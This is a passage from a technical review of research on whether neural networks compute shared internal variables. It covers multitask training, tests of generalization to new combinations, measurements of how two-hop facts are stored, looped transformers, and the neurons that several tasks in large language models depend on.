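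The single-task models also reached high accuracy on most tasks, and a probe could recover coordinates from many of these models. Extra tasks therefore seem to restrict how models arrange the information more than whether they have it. But similarity between two models is only indirect evidence that either one reuses the same coordinates across tasks, because two very similar models could each contain several copies of them.

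A better clue comes from the task of deciding whether two segments cross. Transformers could not learn this task when trained on it alone, but they succeeded when Park added any one of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task builds coordinates that the crossing task can use. If so, a shared solution is easier to find, because gradients from the easier task build the coordinates, and it also takes less capacity to store. Ruling out other ways in which a second task might help would require intervening on the coordinates.

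Park also took a model already trained on all seven tasks and trained it further with 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Most of the new examples came from one task, and the training also included earlier data and a small set of examples covering several tasks. When the main task was measuring angles, the model became much better at using the new cities in all the other tasks too. One would expect this if the tasks used a common location for each city, and the experiment comes close to the test of consistency.

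After further training on distances, by contrast, the model could use the new cities for distances but not for the other tasks. Training on distances and another task together gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. A probe that recovered the old cities' coordinates made errors nearly ten times as large on the new cities when the further training included distances. A model trained with Atlantis from the beginning located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean was not the problem.

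Park's explanation is that gradient descent on the distance task stores new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. A network can therefore use a shared variable to answer questions about familiar things without updating that variable when it learns about something new.

### Which costs the experiments changed

The experiments changed several costs directly, but most of them measured specialization or modularity, neither of which implies reuse.

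| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Test of reuse inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Operations; location of inputs and outputs | Overlap and independence of weights | Yes, for functions |
| Shi and colleagues | Strength and type of penalty | Specialization; accuracy of recombined parts | No |
| Béna and Goodman | Neurons, connections, input correlation | Specialization | No |
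| *Task-structured Modularity* | Number and order of tasks | Modularity | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Type of noise; penalty | Separation of pathways | No |
| Park | Number of tasks; task used to add cities | Similarity between models; transfer across tasks | Indirect |

Experiments provide good causal evidence that L1 penalties, scarce connections and activity-dependent noise make parts of a network more specialized, at least in small networks. The evidence that they create shared variables is much weaker. Csordás and colleagues tested function reuse most directly, but their addition experiment did not vary a resource constraint. Shi and colleagues varied such a constraint in a task where the network could reuse a value, but did not look for a shared value.

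Some of these findings are only correlations. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with unequal task weights, rules that gained accuracy also tended to involve more weights, but the researchers did not change the number of weights independently. In Park's experiments, tasks that produced similar arrangements when trained alone tended to transfer better when Park added new cities, but Park does not claim that making the arrangements more similar would improve transfer. The evidence for a cause of sharing is strongest for the number of tasks, because Park changed it and models then learned a task that they could not learn when trained on it alone. But adding a task also changes the data and the gradients, so this result does not show that saving parameters or energy causes sharing.

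## Behavioural tests: generalizing to new combinations

A network shows *compositional generalization* if it behaves correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in its training data. For example, a network trained on red circles and blue squares might also recognize a red square. Researchers can test this using only the network's inputs and outputs.

Passing a test on new combinations seems to be evidence of shared internal variables. A network that computes colour and shape separately can reuse those variables to handle a red square it has never seen, while one that memorized whole combinations cannot. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes two similar explanations of good performance. A network may break a task into subroutines and compose them, or it may match new inputs to templates it has learned. But a network can also pass without clean variables,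 or have them and still fail.

### What the training data must cover

A failure reveals little about a network if its training data left the right answer open. Suppose the data contain six of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | new |
| Blue | new | seen | seen |
| Green | seen | new | seen |

Suppose also that the network represents each object as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. It can then represent a red triangle by combining three familiar representations, as red circle − blue circle + blue triangle. The circle and blue parts cancel, leaving red + triangle. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if representations are additive in this way and their parts are otherwise independent, two combinations per value are enough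 for a linear classifier to recognize all the others.

The training combinations also have to be connected through shared colours and shapes. With four colours and four shapes, red and blue might appear only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. Each colour and shape then appears in two combinations, but the score for a red triangle can't be calculated by adding and subtracting the scores of training combinations. A classifier could add any amount to its scores for triangles and stars, subtract the same amount from its scores for green and yellow, and still get every training example right, but its score for a red triangle would change.

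*Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar condition for combining operations. A teacher network had several modules, each a set of weights. For each task, it added up the weights of a few modules, and a student network had to reproduce the teacher's outputs without knowing which modules the teacher had used.

Suppose there are six modules, and training covers the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. These pairs include every module, but none connects modules 1, 2 and 3 with modules 4, 5 and 6. The student can still fail on the pair 1–6 because it may have stored the two groups in incompatible formats.

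In a made-up example, each module sets the incoming weights of two hidden units, and the network replaces negative unit outputs with zero before adding them. In the teacher, module 1 has weights (1, 0) and module 6 has weights (−2, 0). They sum to (−1, 0), so an input of 1 gives an output of 0. The student could store modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two units swapped, so that module 6 becomes (0, −2). It would still get every training task right, because no training task combines modules from both groups. On the pair 1–6, however, its weights sum to (1, −2), so the same input gives 1 instead of the teacher's 0. Adding the pair 3–4 to the training data forces the student to store both groups in the same format.

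Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will handle every combination if every module appears in training, the groups are linked, and the student is no larger than the teacher. The number of tasks required grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In the example, 15 tasks are enough, three from each of the five pairs, although the proof assumes unlimited data for each task.

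The condition on size matters because a student with as many modules as there are training tasks can use one for each task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In experiments where tasks switched modules fully on or off, the student's modules matched the teacher's less well once the student had more than eight times as many hidden units or twice as many modules as the teacher. Adjusting the weight decay did not help. When tasks mixed modules in continuously varying amounts, larger students did no worse.

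Even a student that meets all the conditions may store mixtures of the teacher's modules instead of the modules themselves, just as the waist of a bow-tie network can carry the sum and difference of two quantities. The student's behaviour on new combinations would be the same in both cases.

### The visual combination study

Even when the training data determine the right answer, training may not find it. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to recognize two attributes, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. Each value appeared in k combinations during training, and they tested the networks on the remaining combinations.

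With n = 3 and k = 2, as in the grid above, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on new ones. Accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits in new colours, for example, fell by about 78 per cent. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by 3 to 17 per cent. These results favour the networks, because the researchers chose the best version from each training run by its score on the new combinations. An additive representation would have been enough to solve the task, so the networks evidently had not learned one.

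Training on four times as many images of the same combinations still left drops of 60 to 80 per cent. This was expected because the experiment used k = 1. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a network can use shape to answer questions about colour, and training on more images of red squares will not prevent this.

Increasing k is a better test, and it improved accuracy on new combinations. Increasing n also improved accuracy when one combination per value was left out and the size of the dataset was fixed. This second result is harder to interpret because the share of combinations in the training data also rose, from 67 per cent at n = 3 to 90 per cent at n = 10.

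The networks' internal representations also changed with the share of combinations used in training. Below about 10 per cent, a probe often could not recover the attributes reliably, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. Between 25 and 75 per cent, the probe recovered the attributes perfectly, but the networks classified only 60 to 80 per cent of new combinations correctly. A network can therefore hold readable variables that it does not yet use reliably in new combinations. Above 75 per cent, the representations became close to additive, and accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets.

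Training on large, varied collections of images partly helps. Uselis and colleagues estimated the additive parts in pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, using two combinations per value. In each dataset, the best network recognized at least one attribute in new combinations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but no network did so for every attribute.

### More tasks and larger networks

Schug and colleagues found that networks built from modules could generalize to new combinations, while two standard designs without modules could not. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) later showed in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that modules are not always necessary. They trained ordinary feedforward networks on similar tasks, and the networks handled new combinations better as network size and the number of training tasks increased. The number of training tasks they needed grew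 more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

The researchers' explanation is based on how much network capacity each solution needs. A network that memorizes combinations needs capacity for each one, and the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 with 16 modules to 4,960 with 32. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to approximate the general rule grows at most in proportion to the number of modules. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find this compact solution.

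The networks still did worse when the training data left out a module or never combined certain groups of modules. They also did worse when a few modules were rare, though not when a few were especially common. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize the few combinations that contain a rare module without using much capacity. The break-even rule gives a similar prediction, since a quantity with few users may not justify a shared computation.

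The two studies' findings on spare capacity seem to conflict, since it harmed Schug and colleagues' students but helped Redhardt and colleagues' networks. The studies used different architectures, and Redhardt and colleagues supplied new examples throughout training, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

The number of variables can affect generalization even when the relevant ones are known. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) trained a network to learn how hidden variables jointly affect what an agent observes, as season and time of day jointly affect the light. The network learned a set of vectors for each variable, which determined how that variable interacted with others. A tenth of the variables never appeared together in training, and the test episodes used only these. The network succeeded in the test episodes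 only if the simulated world contained enough variables. With too few, it learned the other variables but could not combine the ones kept apart in training. Perhaps each variable then had so few partners that the network could do well in training with vectors suited only to those particular pairs.

### Modular layout and reused modules

Researchers can also build the parts into a network by hand. According to *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), modular networks do better than nonmodular ones on tasks from visual question answering to robotics, but there is no theoretical explanation for this. One difficulty is that the benefit may come from the network's layout, from reusing the same module, or from both.

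Suppose a network must detect the same pattern in four patches of an image. A modular layout gives each patch its own detector, so no detector has to learn to ignore the other three patches. If the detectors also share weights, each image provides four training examples for the shared detector, whereas separate detectors would get one each. Csordás and colleagues cite this extra training as a main advantage of reuse.

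Patil and colleagues compared networks ranging from dense ones, with no built-in knowledge of the task, to hierarchies of modules that shared weights. They credit the gains to module reuse in particular, and attribute its advantage when data is scarce to modules specializing more and to less redundancy. Good generalization in a modular network is therefore not evidence that the layout alone caused it.

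### Failing with the variables in place

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave networks the variables from the start, as two coordinates, x and y, in separate input units. The network had to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training data included every value of x and every value of y but left out the combinations in a central region.

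When asked for a spot in that region, the networks drew several spots elsewhere. The result resembled training images with the right x laid over training images with the right y. Later layers had mixed the two coordinates again and stored whole examples. Liang and colleagues then used a different architecture or specially chosen training data to make the networks translate each coordinate into pixels separately, and these networks generalized well.

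A network can also infer a variable correctly and then fail to use it. In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024), a transformer had to infer from examples which of six modules a task combined, and then answer a new question. A probe trained only on familiar combinations could be used to identify the right modules from the transformer's activations on new combinations, but the transformer's answers on those combinations were poor.

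Kobayashi and colleagues then made all the information about the task pass through a bottleneck, whose output set the weights of a small network that computed the answer. This version generalized. It also did much worse when the training data left the modules in unlinked groups, while the ordinary transformer was almost unaffected. This suggests that only the version with the bottleneck had learned to combine modules. The ordinary transformer could in principle have represented the same solution, but training did not find it.

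Redhardt and colleagues found a closer match between readable variables and performance. In one condition, they specified each task only through examples. A linear probe on the input could not identify the modules, but a probe on the third layer predicted their strengths with an R² of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), so the network had computed these variables itself. Across training conditions, networks whose modules were easier to read also generalized better. In another condition, the input listed the modules explicitly, and the networks that failed to generalize had lost this information in their deeper layers.

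### Passing without learned variables

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analyse models whose hidden layers are random and fixed, so training changes only the final readout. These models cannot learn a new intermediate variable, but they can still pass some tests of compositional generalization because their output for a new pair of components must be a sum f(first) + g(second). This is the right form for tasks where each component has a hidden value and the correct answer is the sum of those values.

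The same restriction makes other tasks impossible. Suppose A and B belong to one group and C and D to another, and the model must decide whether two items belong together. For new pairs, f(A) + g(B) and f(C) + g(D) should be above some threshold, while f(A) + g(D) and f(C) + g(B) should be below it. But the first two scores have the same total as the last two, so they cannot both be above the threshold while the last two are below it. Passing a test like this therefore gives more information about what a network has learned than passing an additive one.

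These models can also fail on additive tasks. For a familiar pair, the output is a sum plus an extra term specific to that pair, which may supply part of the answer. If the correct answer is 7, for example, the sum might supply 6 and the extra term 1. A new pair has no such term, so the model would give 6 even if the correct answer were also 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. A model can also fail by relying on a shortcut, such as a component that happens to predict the answer in the training data. The theory matched the behaviour of several kinds of deep network on additive tasks.

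### What a pass or a failure indicates

A network that passes on a large set of new combinations probably did not just memorize the ones it trained on. It could still compute the same variable more than once, since a network that computes a+b separately for (a+b)c and (a+b)² would also pass.

A network may fail on new combinations because the training data did not determine the answer, because the network did not compute the variables, or because later layers did not use them. Checking which combinations are linked by the training data can rule out the first explanation, and a probe can help distinguish the other two. If a probe finds the variable, an intervention can test whether the answer depends on it.

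Researchers can detect duplication without looking inside a network by measuring its capacity, because every extra copy takes up weights. For example, a transformer that stores facts twice to answer questions that require two lookups can hold fewer distinct facts.

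## Measuring storage: facts that must be looked up twice

To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model can look up Bob's mother, Ann, and then look up Ann's boss, Carl. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question and Ann the *bridge entity*. Ann is an internal variable because the question never names her. Each question asks for only one thing about her, but the model must be able to look up any relation for her, such as her boss or her employer. The model could reuse the same lookup function for both hops.

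An ordinary transformer cannot easily use one stored copy of a fact for both lookups, since each pass runs its early layers only once. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) measured how much information transformers could hold to test whether they store each fact twice instead.

### Three ways to store the answers

Suppose there are N people, and each has R relations to other people chosen at random. Specifying one person takes log₂ N bits. A model could memorize the answer to each two-hop question separately, store each relation once and apply the same lookup twice, or keep one copy of the lookup in its early layers and another in its late layers. With 1,000 people and 17 relations each, log₂ N is about 9.97, and the three designs need the following amounts of storage.

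| Design | Bits needed | With N = 1,000 and R = 17 | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer memorized | N R² log₂ N | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |
| One lookup, applied twice | N R log₂ N | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of the lookup | 2 N R log₂ N | 339,000 | 169,000 |

The last column uses an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that fully trained transformers store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100,000 parameters could answer every question only by storing one copy of the lookup and applying it twice. A model with 200,000 parameters would also have room for two copies, but neither model could memorize all the answers.

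### From errors to bits

Johnston and colleagues invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations and four properties, such as a birth city. The relations were independent, so a model could not work out a person's children from other people's parents. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters until the loss had practically stopped falling, which typically took about 10 million steps. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question.

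They estimated a model's information content by subtracting its remaining error, in bits, from the number of bits needed to specify all the facts. For example, specifying one person out of 1,000 takes 9.97 bits. If the model gives the right person a probability of ½, its error is 1 bit, so it has stored about 8.97 bits of that fact.

Two-hop questions require two lookups, so the error has to be divided between them, and the estimate of how much the model stores depends on whether it reuses one lookup or keeps two copies. If it reuses one lookup that is right with probability p, the final answer is right with probability about p², so a two-hop probability of ¼ implies ½ for each lookup. If it keeps two copies, perfect answers imply about twice as many stored bits. The researchers calculated the stored content under each design and checked which result agreed with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter.

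The assumption of two copies fitted the results far better than the other designs did. On this assumption, the smallest models had learned to do little more than guess. As the models grew, their content rose to almost 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as they came close to knowing the whole dataset.

The comparison depends on the figure of 2 bits per parameter. With the same training settings, Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions, though earlier runs with other settings had come closer to 2. That difference is small compared with the factor of two between storing one copy of the facts and storing two. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a much higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by having models memorize random data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses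 factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are secret, treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. If Johnston and colleagues' models could hold nearly 4 bits per parameter, storing 2 would not mean they were full. But their own one-hop measurements are a better guide to the models' capacity, because they used the same kind of facts.

### Facts learned in the wrong place

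The three designs also imply different results on new questions. Johnston and colleagues removed seven kinds of material from the two-hop training questions: particular first people, first relations, bridge people, final attributes, pairs of first person and relation, pairs of bridge person and attribute, and complete questions. Every fact still appeared in a one-hop question.

A model that memorized answers should fail on all seven kinds. A model with a single lookup should succeed on all of them, since it could use any fact in either position. A model with two copies of each fact should succeed only on the missing complete questions, because both halves of those had appeared in the right positions in other questions. The transformers matched this last prediction in every case. So a model can learn from a one-hop question that Ann's boss is Carl and still not have that fact stored where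 it can be used for the second hop.

When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it needed only one copy of each fact, because the early layers could process "Ann" like any other input once her name was in the text. The measured content exceeded what two copies would allow and approached the amount expected for one. These models always handled new pairs of bridge person and attribute, never handled new first people, and gave mixed results on other kinds of generalization. Capacity is therefore an imperfect guide to how a model will generalize.

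### Small models that kept memorizing

With R relations, memorizing every answer takes R/2 times as many bits as storing the lookup twice, which is 8.5 times as many for 17 relations but only twice as many for four. When Johnston and colleagues cut the number of relations to four, some small models memorized the two-hop answers separately. These models learned the one-hop facts barely better than chance and failed on every kind of new question, even though they had enough capacity to do much better by storing the lookup twice.

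The researchers suggest that these models were trapped. With four relations, each two-hop question came up 2.5 times as often in training as each one-hop question, so memorizing two-hop answers reduced the loss fastest, and those answers filled the available capacity. To learn the one-hop facts, which composition requires, a model would then have had to lose some memorized answers, which would have raised its loss at first. Training therefore ended in a solution that needs more storage and performs worse. With 17 relations, the frequency ratio was only about 0.6. Changing the number of relations changed both the storage required and the question frequencies, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

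### Finding the bridge entity

Johnston and colleagues also looked for the bridge person with linear probes, but largely failed to find one. In their largest probed model, with 13.6 million parameters, a probe in the last layer at the relation word had an error of 3.81 for the bridge person and 3.82 for an arbitrary relation of the first person, compared with 6.47 for guessing. The activations therefore held information about Bob's relations in general, with hardly any emphasis on his mother. The probes also didn't distinguish the designs. When two models with 890,320 parameters each were compared, the bridge person was easier to read in the one that had memorized its answers, though that model also had fewer facts to learn and answered more accurately.

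In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did locate the bridge entity. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, together with 273,600 two-hop questions. They then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, a method called the *logit lens*. By layer 5, the activations at the first relation gave the bridge entity a high probability.

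They then tested whether the model used these activations. Replacing them with noise reduced accuracy, so the answer did depend on them. They also replaced them with activations for the same entity found through a different fact, for example using those for Ann as Dave's teacher in place of those for Ann as Bob's mother. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. As training continued, the answer increasingly stayed correct, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at the same time. The model had gradually come to encode an entity the same way however it had found it, as a shared variable requires.

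Even with the bridge in place, the model failed whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns to answer one-hop questions. When it answers "Who is Ann's boss?", its lower layers find Carl, and its upper layers only pass that answer to the output. The upper layers are therefore never trained to look up the boss from an internal representation of Ann. In support, a linear map from layer 5 reproduced the final activations almost perfectly for one-hop questions but much less well for two-hop ones. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, starting from internal representations instead of words, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. This supports the storage measurements, since the upper layers had to learn the facts separately.

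Zhang and colleagues' model eventually answered two-hop questions whose first-hop facts it had seen only in one-hop questions, while Johnston and colleagues' models never did. Capacity may explain the difference. By a rough count, Zhang and colleagues' 40,000 facts contain about 440,000 bits, and a transformer of the shape they used has over 50 million parameters. Many of Johnston and colleagues' models, by contrast, were close to their storage capacity.

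### Identity bridges

Learning that Bob's mother is Ann teaches a model to produce Ann's name, and learning that Ann's boss is Carl teaches it to read her name, but neither fact requires the model to represent Ann the same way in both cases. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this by replacing the activations for "Ann" in "Ann's boss" with those from after "Bob's mother". The model could not then answer "Carl".

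They then added training examples, called *identity bridges*, in which both the input and the correct output are "Ann". With one first-hop relation per person, several kinds of transformer now answered almost every two-hop question, although the training data contained none. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) report a similar contrast in *Feature Resemblance*. Their GPT-2 model answered 99.7 per cent of questions when trained with identity bridges and none when trained without them. The cosine similarity between its representations of the first entity and the bridge entity was 0.96 with identity bridges and 0.016 without. They also prove that a simplified transformer fails at two-hop reasoning unless its training data include identity bridges.

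However, an identity bridge can produce the right answer without two lookups. Lin and colleagues show how this happens in a model where each input word adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. The identity example makes "Ann" raise the score for Ann, and the second fact makes "Ann" raise the score for Carl. "Bob" also has to raise the score for Ann. Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which such patterns repeat, so "Bob" comes to raise the score for Carl as well. The model can then answer "Bob's mother's boss" without ever finding Ann, because "boss" raises the score for everyone who could be the answer to a second hop, and "Bob" puts Carl ahead of the others.

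This shortcut works only if Bob has one relevant relation. The model can represent Bob as similar to his mother, but not to his mother, his teacher and his landlord all at once. Xu and colleagues' test cannot detect this problem because it leaves out the first relation. They in effect ask the model for Bob's boss and count Ann's boss as correct. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy and brought the activations after "Bob's mother" closer to those for "Ann". Pressure towards small weights can therefore favour a common format as well as a shared feature.

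The shortcut also appears in pretrained language models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned such models on single facts and examined the two-hop questions that the models then answered correctly. For a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, they tried the prompt "[novel title] was born in the city of", which skips the author. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the author's birthplace after this prompt too, so the models had linked the novel directly to the city.

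### Running the same layers again

In a looped transformer, a single copy of a fact could serve both hops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looping does not increase how much a model can store. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters held about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops.

Looping did help models combine what they had stored. One task was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model was right 7.5 per cent of the time, and running its two layers six times raised this to 78 per cent. A model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation with six times as many layers to store, reached only 34.8 per cent. (The storage test used one-hop facts, so it does not directly confirm that looping halves the storage needed for two-hop questions.)

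Looping also let Zhang and colleagues' model use facts that had never served as a second hop. They made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84 per cent when both were. On questions in natural language, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. Sharing weights also changed the format of the bridge entity's representation. The cosine similarity between the bridge's activations at layer 5 and the same entity's activations at layer 1 was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model.

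Yet loops do not guarantee a common format. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two separate sets of 500 entities, with two-hop questions about only the first set. It correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about the first set and 8.3 per cent about the second. After the first loop, the model's output layer gave the right bridge a probability of almost 1 in both sets. But the activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents its name at the input. Mixing that embedding into the activations in roughly equal parts, without further training, raised accuracy on both sets to nearly 100 per cent. The second loop had the fact it needed and received the right entity, but in a form it could not use.

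Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested how much format matters by building three looped designs that pass the bridge to the second loop as an embedding. Two of the three correctly answered nearly all questions about the second set of entities, while ordinary looped models, eight-layer models and Fu and colleagues' improved design all answered at most 1.2 per cent. When they changed one of the new designs to pass on its raw activations instead of the embedding, its average accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, although the activations still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9 per cent of questions.

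Those results come from models trained to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word. When the best design was trained to predict every word, its accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average and then fell to 49 per cent. The model could still recall both facts separately and find the bridge, but for unknown reasons it could no longer use the bridge in the second hop.

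The amount of practice may explain why some plain looped models succeed and others fail. The models that failed were trained on few two-hop questions per fact. Zhang and Chen used two or four, and Fu and colleagues used two for each fact in the first set. The models that succeeded, in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study and in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), were trained on about seven. More questions give the second loop more chances to learn to use the first loop's output. But the tests also differed. The successful models were tested on a small share of facts that had never appeared in two-hop training questions, while the others were tested on a whole set of entities that had never appeared in them.

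### Editing a chain of ten lookups

Kohli and colleagues found that running more loops let their models follow longer chains of facts, but that past a certain point extra loops made the answers worse. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined one of these models on chains of ten relations. Using probes, they could read the entities in the order of the chain.

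They then replaced only the part of the activations that identified the current entity, taking the replacement from another chain with the same remaining relations. After edits at the start of loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97 per cent of cases, which was 68 to 82 percentage points more often than after random edits of the same size. The next two entities in the chain usually changed within one further loop. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity through different relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. The current entity therefore comes close to passing all three tests for a variable, at least in this model, though each entity in a chain is still used only for the next lookup.

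In a looped model, a variable can also take several loops to become available. In a separate experiment with one-hop facts and eight loops, Massoli and colleagues found that facts were almost fully readable after about four loops when the model had learned facts about 20,000 people, but only after nearly seven with 100,000. Training the model to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, made the facts readable after the first loop, so the delay came from the training and not from a limit of the architecture.

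### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Large language models show the same difficulty in some cases. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. One possible reason is that the natural fact had appeared in many contexts during pretraining, which gave the models more chances to store it at the depth where it was needed.

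Accuracy on two-hop questions improves slowly with scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested such questions about birth years. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), reached about 50 per cent, although recall of single facts was nearly perfect. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Larger commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without writing any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent.

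These scores do not show whether the models keep two copies of their facts, use shortcuts or do something else. Lin and colleagues cite *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) for evidence that the final answer can become readable in a language model before the bridge does, which does not fit a simple sequence of two lookups. Capacity measurements cannot answer this question for these models either, because the method requires knowing how many bits of fact the training data contain.

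## Observations of shared variables in large language models

Researchers controlled the costs in most of the experiments so far, but they cannot easily do this with large language models, which take too much computation to train repeatedly with different penalties. Instead, they compare how finished models handle different tasks or languages, or compare models of different sizes. They also *fine-tune* a model, training it a little further on new examples, and check what else changes. These comparisons can reveal shared variables, but they rarely show which cost led to the sharing, because models that differ in size usually also differ in training data and ability.

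### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

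Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, the researchers calculated

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.4. A neuron whose activations differ more but whose gradient is 0 scores 0, because the answer does not depend on it. The score estimates the effect of an intervention without performing it, so the researchers could score more than a million neurons at once.

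Each task's list contained the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random lists of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

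The researchers then tested the neurons by intervention. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations from the alternative version of the second task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the first task | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall in accuracy within the domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
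|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning.

The neuron overlap within each domain is not just a product of the test materials, although tasks in the same domain often have similar wording. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping them by the meaning of the prompts scored at most 0.39. Given the same tasks, GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

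The domains are only partly separate. Among the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but among the top 5 per cent it was only 1.4 times as high. Longer lists overlap more in any case, but the smaller ratio also suggests that the domains share many of the less important neurons.

Han and colleagues argue that saving energy cannot explain the specialization, since nothing in the models' training penalizes active neurons. They suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another. That is plausible, but they did not vary interference, and other pressures can also separate computations, as L1 penalties and scarce connections did in small networks.

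### Why overlap is not yet a shared variable

Two tasks with high overlap depend on the same parts of a network, but those parts may do something different in each task, as the attention heads did in Mohapatra and Bassett's study.

Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, which adds to the uncertainty. Two arithmetic tasks must both produce a number there, so neurons that help output numbers could appear on both lists even if the model does the two calculations separately.

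The intervention also cannot show whether the neurons carry the same quantity in different tasks, because the replacement activations came from the same task as the question. If some neurons carried a sum in an addition problem and the length of a loop in a coding problem, replacing their activations would lower accuracy on both tasks, even though they carry no common quantity. The experiment is good evidence that several tasks depend on the same neurons, but it does not check consistency, one of the three tests for a variable.

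Researchers could test whether two tasks use the same representation of a sum by moving activations from one task to the other. For example, they could record the relevant activations while the model computes 86 + 16, then insert them while it predicts the output of a program that adds 86 and 15. If the tasks share the representation, the predicted output should change from 101 to 102.

### One grammar in many languages

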